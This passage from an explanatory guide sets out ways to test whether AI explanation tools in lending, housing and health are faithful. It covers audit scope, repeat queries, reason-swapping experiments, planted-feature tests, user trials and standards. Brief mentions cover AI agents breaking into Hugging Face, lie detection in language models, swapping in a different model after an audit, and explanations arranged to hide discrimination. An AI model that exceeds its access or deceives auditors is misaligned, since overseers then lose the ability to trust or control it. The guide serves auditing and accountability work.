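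The buyer can also trace the vendor's citations. For each important claim, someone reads the result in the cited source, not just the abstract, which may overstate it, and checks the vendor's sentence against that result for each of the five shifts. They also check whether the product uses the same method as the study, and whether the study's data and participants resemble the buyer's. This takes someone used to reading research an hour or two per citation. In Zest AI's case, a reader could have found in an afternoon that neither of the 2017 papers tested its method on loans.

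Audit reports need similar scrutiny, starting with their scope. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Their findings may be excellent, but describing the incident only as "independently investigated" would leave out these limits.

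A buyer can also check who paid for an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires them and "third-party" if it doesn't, but a vendor that advertises a third-party audit may mean either. An audit the vendor paid for can still be valuable, and HireVue's led the company to change how it scored short answers. The buyer should still know who agreed the scope.

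The audit report should name the version tested, and the buyer should ask whether that version is still the one on sale. In theory, a company could pass an audit and then deploy a different model that gives the same answers on the audited cases. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, prove that testing more cases reduces the scope for this but doesn't eliminate it. Their proof assumes a company that is determined to cheat and has unlimited computing power, so it isn't grounds for suspecting an ordinary vendor, but it is a good reason to run some fresh cases on the live system after the audit.

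However carefully the buyer reads, documents can't establish that the product works as they describe.

### With queries

The easiest check for a buyer with a test account is to submit the same case more than once. A scoring formula should give the same result every time, but a system built on a language model may not. If the same application scores 71 in one run and 40 in the next, an explanation of the first score leaves out something important.

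Anyone who can operate the product could repeat 100 cases in a day or so. If no result changes, the true share of unstable cases could still be as high as about 3%, because dividing three by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit when a test finds no failures. The buyer can also make changes that shouldn't matter, such as abbreviating "Street" in an address.

Counterfactual explanations are especially easy to check. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000. A tester can enter the same application with an income of £45,000 and check whether the system approves it. They should then try £46,000 and £50,000, since a person who gets a pay rise is unlikely to earn exactly £45,000. If the system approves £45,000 and refuses £46,000, the explanation is true but the applicant can't rely on it.

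Fifty such checks would take a day or two. The lender needs to keep the old version of the system available, because otherwise a failed check might only mean that the model has changed since the letter went out. Even if all fifty counterfactuals hold, the tester won't know whether the lender could have suggested easier changes to the applicants, or whether it left out a change that it would have been embarrassed to disclose.

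Buyers may not get even this much access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the largest AI developers, reports that outsiders often get only query access, and only at the developer's discretion.

### With explanations and queries: a worked example

When the test account also returns the system's reasons, the buyer can check whether those reasons affect the outcome. The lender and its results in this example are invented.

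A lender has bought a tool that lists the reasons for each refusal. To test the tool, the lender draws two separate random samples of 200 refused applicants each. For the first sample, an analyst takes the input that the tool named as the top reason, replaces it with the typical value among approved applicants, and runs the application again. For the second, the analyst does the same to an input picked at random. The lender writes down these rules before the test so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results.

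| | Top stated reason changed | Random input changed |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Refusals reversed | 118 | 46 |
| Share reversed | 59% | 23% |

The difference is 59 − 23 = 36 percentage points. Another pair of samples would give a slightly different figure, so the analyst calculates a 95% interval:

0.36 ± 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 200 + 0.23 × 0.77 / 200) = 0.36 ± 0.09

The interval runs from about 27 to 45 points. All of it is well above zero, so the tool's advantage is very unlikely to be due to luck in choosing the samples. With 50 applicants in each sample and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 18 to 54 points.

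The second sample provides a comparison that Blattner and colleagues included in the FinRegLab study but Zest AI left out when it tested its own reasons. Here, giving a refused applicant an approved applicant's value on a random input reversed the decision 23% of the time.

In the first sample, 82 refusals stood after the analyst changed the top reason, but some of those reasons may still have been real. Suppose the earlier hypothetical lender refuses anyone who scores 15 or more. An applicant with a missed payment and a nearly full credit card scores 60. Removing the missed payment cuts the score to 20, so it was a real reason, but the credit card alone is still enough for a refusal. The analyst should therefore record how far each score moved as well as whether the decision changed.

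A reversal also doesn't prove that the tool named the *main* reason, because changing another input might have reversed the decision too. To check, the lender could draw a third sample and change the input named as the second reason on each list. If that reversed 57% of refusals, the order of the tool's reasons would mean very little.

The test has other limits:

- Beating random inputs is a low bar if the model has hundreds of inputs and most of them barely matter. A tougher rival would be a "tool" that blames high debt for every refusal. If that did equally well, the lender would be paying for very little.
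- The analyst needs to change linked inputs together, such as a card's balance and the percentage used, to avoid testing impossible applicants.
- An average can hide a badly served group. The overall figure would still be about 59% if the rate were 62% for nine-tenths of applicants and only 30% for the rest. A sample of 200 would include about 20 people from the smaller group, too few for a reliable estimate.
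- The result applies to this version of the model and this lender's applicants.

An analyst with a spreadsheet could do the work in about a week, or much faster if the vendor allows bulk submissions.

The lender may also want to use the result to enforce its contract. Suppose the vendor promised that changing the top reason would reverse at least 55% of refusals. The test found 59%, but the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 66%, so the lender hasn't proved whether the vendor kept its promise. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever disputes it has the burden of proof. A contract with a numerical promise should therefore state which side has the burden of proof. If the rate stayed at 59%, the vendor would need about 600 cases to show that it was above 55%.

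### With the full model

A buyer or auditor with full access to the model and its training data can run tests that need an engineer with machine learning experience, probably for several weeks. One is the randomisation check that Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps. The engineer randomises the model's weights, and the tool fails if its explanations hardly change.

A *planted-feature test* gives the engineer something that is otherwise missing, a reason known to be right. For a credit model, it could work like this:

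1. Copy the training records and add a meaningless "branch code" to each.
2. Change the copies so that nearly everyone from branch 7 appears to have defaulted.
3. Train a new model on the altered records.
4. Switch the code on some applications to confirm that the new model relies on it.
5. Run the explanation tool on refused applicants from branch 7 and count how often it names the code.

A tool that names the code in 20 of 100 such refusals has failed. One that names it in 95 can find an obvious cue in a model built for the test, but might still miss a subtler one in the live model. The planted-hint experiments on language models use the same idea without retraining.

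The engineer can also find out which baseline the tool uses and how it groups related inputs, then count how many applicants would get a different top reason under another reasonable baseline or grouping. A lender ought to know whether that share is 3% or 40%, and few vendors are likely to volunteer the figure.

Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that tests which scramble the model, change the inputs or retrain the model measure different things, and that none covers every aspect of faithfulness. An engineer should therefore run more than one and report all the results, even if they conflict. Dembinsky and colleagues list an earlier review that found 86 measures in 17 public toolkits, so the engineer doesn't have to write every test from scratch. The buyer should choose the tests in advance, because a vendor with so many available could run a dozen and report only the two that its product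 passed.

### A small trial with the intended users

None of these tests can show that a housing officer or a doctor will make better decisions with the explanation. To find that out, the buyer has to watch some officers or doctors use it. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, only 12% had run a user study in their recent project, while 44% had compared explanations with expert knowledge.

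The council could recruit 24 housing officers and give each of them 20 past applications for which it knows the right answer. The system's ranking should be wrong in eight of the 20, because a trial without errors can't show whether officers catch them. Half the officers would see only the ranking, and the other half would also see the system's reasons. The main result would be how many wrong rankings each group rejected. The council should also count how many correct rankings each group rejected, since an explanation that merely made officers suspicious would raise both numbers.

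Preparing the cases might take a week, and each officer would need a morning. The trial could detect only a large effect. Each group would make 96 judgments about wrong rankings. If one group rejected 40% and the other 55%, a simple 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1 to 29 percentage points. The true uncertainty is greater, because the council would learn less from eight answers by one officer than from eight answers by different people.

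A third group could see reasons taken from other applicants' files. If this group did as well as the officers who saw the right reasons, the content of the explanations wouldn't be what was helping. This is an easy safeguard against a problem Dembinsky and colleagues mention, that people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully. They also report that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background, which is another reason to measure decisions instead of satisfaction.

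### When an explanation hides discrimination

A company may deliberately choose or arrange its explanations so that a discriminatory model looks acceptable, and researchers have shown that this is possible with several common kinds of explanation. The tests described so far are based on the assumption that a misleading explanation is an honest mistake.

Insurers often give boards and regulators charts of how a model's predictions vary with a characteristic such as the driver's age. Huang and Hooker, who study insurance and statistics, worked with their colleague Xin to alter a model so that its chart looked neutral on age while its predictions for real policyholders stayed largely the same. In an article for the Wharton business school, Huang and Hooker call this "interpretability arbitrage". They offer no evidence of how often insurers do it.

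A provider can mislead people with true counterfactual explanations by choosing which ones to give, because many can be true of the same decision. A lender could truthfully tell a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years in work, without mentioning that she would also have got it as a man. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) found that this sort of selection is usually very hard for an outside auditor to detect.

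Hinns and colleagues describe an example in which the auditor had the lender's code, its model and its stated rule for choosing explanations. The explanations matched the rule in the first 10 cases, but when the auditor checked 100 cases, 8 did not. A check of only 10 would have missed the problem. When auditors have only the explanations, Hinns and colleagues consider detection infeasible under almost all realistic conditions.

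Explanations vary a lot even without deliberate selection. Rerunning the same method with a different random starting point often changed them more than deliberate selection did. In 25 out of 100 comparisons, the selected explanations even scored better on a standard quality measure. An auditor who finds an odd pattern therefore can't conclude that the company is hiding something. Reproducing the company's explanations doesn't rule this out either, because the company may have tried other settings without reporting the results.

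Prevention looks more promising than detection. Hinns and colleagues want companies to disclose their whole procedure for producing explanations, including settings and random starting points, and regulators to agree on a standard procedure for each sector. A lender that must commit to a rule before seeing any applicant's explanations has much less room to choose among them.

Huang and Hooker recommend comparing the model's actual decisions across groups of real customers, such as age bands. Changing the explanations cannot affect the result. The comparison requires records of who belongs to which group, which a lender may not have, and it doesn't show whether each customer was given the right reason for the decision.

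### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on Cathy O'Neil's blog, mathbabe, answers each of their five objections. O'Neil's firm audited HireVue.

| Limit of black-box audits, according to Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| There are too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter | Auditors can use all the historical data and see how the system treated real people |
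| Auditors can't study the system's parts separately | An audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and others can find out where |
| Results depend on the tests chosen, and a system can pass them with biased reasoning underneath | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Explanation methods that rely on queries are often unreliable, and people can manipulate them | True, because explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense" |
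| The results offer little help with fixing a failure | Auditors who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil's replies are convincing for an audit of discrimination, which examines what happened to people. They are weaker for a new product, which has no history, and for rare failures that the records don't contain. A US lender must also give refused applicants accurate reasons, whether or not reasons are worth having, so the fourth reply doesn't remove the need to check them.

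Casper and colleagues may expect too much from white-box explanation methods. They argue that access to a model's internals gives auditors better tools for explaining decisions, but some of those tools have done badly in tests. Integrated gradients, which needs a model's internals, performed close to chance in most of the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. Full access is more useful for checking an explanation, as with the planted branch code, than for producing one that needs no checking.

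Companies resist giving such access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to limit the risk, such as a remote interface that runs the auditor's analysis without releasing the model, or a secure room at the developer's offices. They point out that financial auditors handle confidential information under strict rules, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. A regulator could set up similar arrangements for AI audits, but a hospital couldn't do so on its own.

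Cen and Alur consider query access the minimum an audit needs, partly because the evidence clearly comes from the system itself, and because an auditor can reuse the same tests when the developer changes the model. But they accept that it isn't always enough, since it can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access matters by training small neural networks to act as auditors. The answer depended on the task:

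- To estimate how differently a model treated two groups, more queries and a larger auditing network helped much more than a view inside the model. The model's outputs already contained the necessary information.
- To detect whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance, however many queries it had. Access to raw scores and internal layers improved the results.
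- To detect lies by language models, one internal layer and 100 examples worked slightly better on average than 3,000 examples with no view inside. But auditors with full access that were nearly perfect on the kind of lie they had trained on did much worse on new kinds.

The first two results come from small classifiers with five inputs, trained on artificial data, so the figures won't apply to a commercial credit model. The general pattern supports O'Neil on discrimination and Casper and colleagues on dishonest answers. None of the three tasks was to check an explanation.

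*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats a local explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to match the model for a certain range of similar cases. The auditor receives a random set of cases with their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate how often the rules fail. Testing a rule requires other cases within its range, so the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of all cases that the smallest range covers. If a rule covers one applicant in 10,000, the auditor would need about 10,000 records to expect even one person to test it on.

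The ranges can be far smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with d inputs where any straight-line explanation of certain cases either disagrees with the model at least a sixth of the time or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion. They conclude that refused applicants could never be sure the explanations were true, even if they pooled their letters, and that only an auditor with more access to the model might be able to.

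The result doesn't cover Shapley values, which come with no stated range. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also accept that auditors can check some explanations for tables with few columns, such as a rule that the model refuses nearly everyone with debts above one figure and income below another. Their auditor has to take whatever cases arrive, but a buyer with a test account can create cases close to the one it wants to check, which makes the worked example possible with only 400 applicants.

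*XAudit* (2022) reports more encouraging results for auditors who use explanations to learn about a model. In its experiments, explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries needed, although the worst cases still required many. This doesn't contradict the more pessimistic result, because *XAudit* assumes that the explanations are correct and leaves approximate or incorrect ones to future work.

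### What the standards require

A buyer might instead ask for a product that meets a recognised standard. The most relevant is ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, on the explainability and interpretability of AI systems, which ISO published in September 2025 (ISO, 2025). According to its scope, it describes approaches and methods that can meet the explainability objectives of groups such as industry, policymakers and end users. ISO says it also gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives at each stage of a system's life.

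That scope mentions no pass mark. A vendor could truthfully write that it "followed ISO/IEC TS 6254 when choosing an explanation method". If the vendor instead claims that its explanations are "ISO-certified as accurate", a buyer should ask who tested them and what score they needed.

Other official documents come closer to naming the right property but set no threshold. Casper and colleagues quote a NIST report that stresses explanation accuracy, meaning that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output". According to *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), the transparency standard IEEE 7001-2021 covers the need to build transparency and explainability mechanisms into AI systems. The paper also cites a proposed definition with adjustable parts, which could make some aspects of explainability measurable.

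There is no agreed test of faithfulness, so a single pass mark for every use would be premature. A pass mark for one narrow use would be more realistic. For example, banks and their supervisors could agree on how to choose the reasons given for a credit refusal and how often changing them must affect the score.

### A minimum set of checks, and a fuller one

A small council or clinic could do the following in about two weeks of staff time, for a system that affects people's housing, health or income:

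1. Rewrite "explainable" as a statement that a test could disprove, and attach it to the contract.
2. Trace the two or three claims that matter most to their sources, and read any audit for its scope, payer and version.
3. Submit 50 of its own cases twice, and try out the changes named in 50 counterfactual explanations if the product gives them.
4. Change the top stated reason in 100 cases and a random input in another 100. With the percentages from the worked example, the interval would run from about 23 to 49 points, which is precise enough to expose a useless tool.
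5. Ask five or six members of staff to work through 20 past cases, some with known errors, and explain aloud what they think the reasons mean. This is too small for statistics but will reveal misunderstandings.

The second check is probably enough for a tool that drafts meeting notes. A buyer that can't get a test account should treat the vendor's explanations as unverified and make sure staff can reach decisions without them.

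A bank or regulator can afford much more, and its decisions affect more people. It should add:

- samples large enough to report results separately for groups such as older applicants, with the second stated reason and a fixed rule such as "always blame debt" as extra comparisons;
- a comparison of actual decisions across groups, whatever the explanations look like;
- a written procedure for producing explanations, fixed in advance, that covers the baseline, the grouping of inputs and any random settings;
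- randomisation and planted-feature tests by an engineer who doesn't work for the vendor;
- a randomised trial with the staff who will use the explanations, and a separate comprehension test with customers if they will receive them;
- a repeat of the main tests on fresh cases after every change to the model, without telling the vendor which cases.

A regulator, unlike any single buyer, can also run the same tests on several vendors' products and name each vendor in the published results. This would give small buyers a comparison they could not afford to make themselves.
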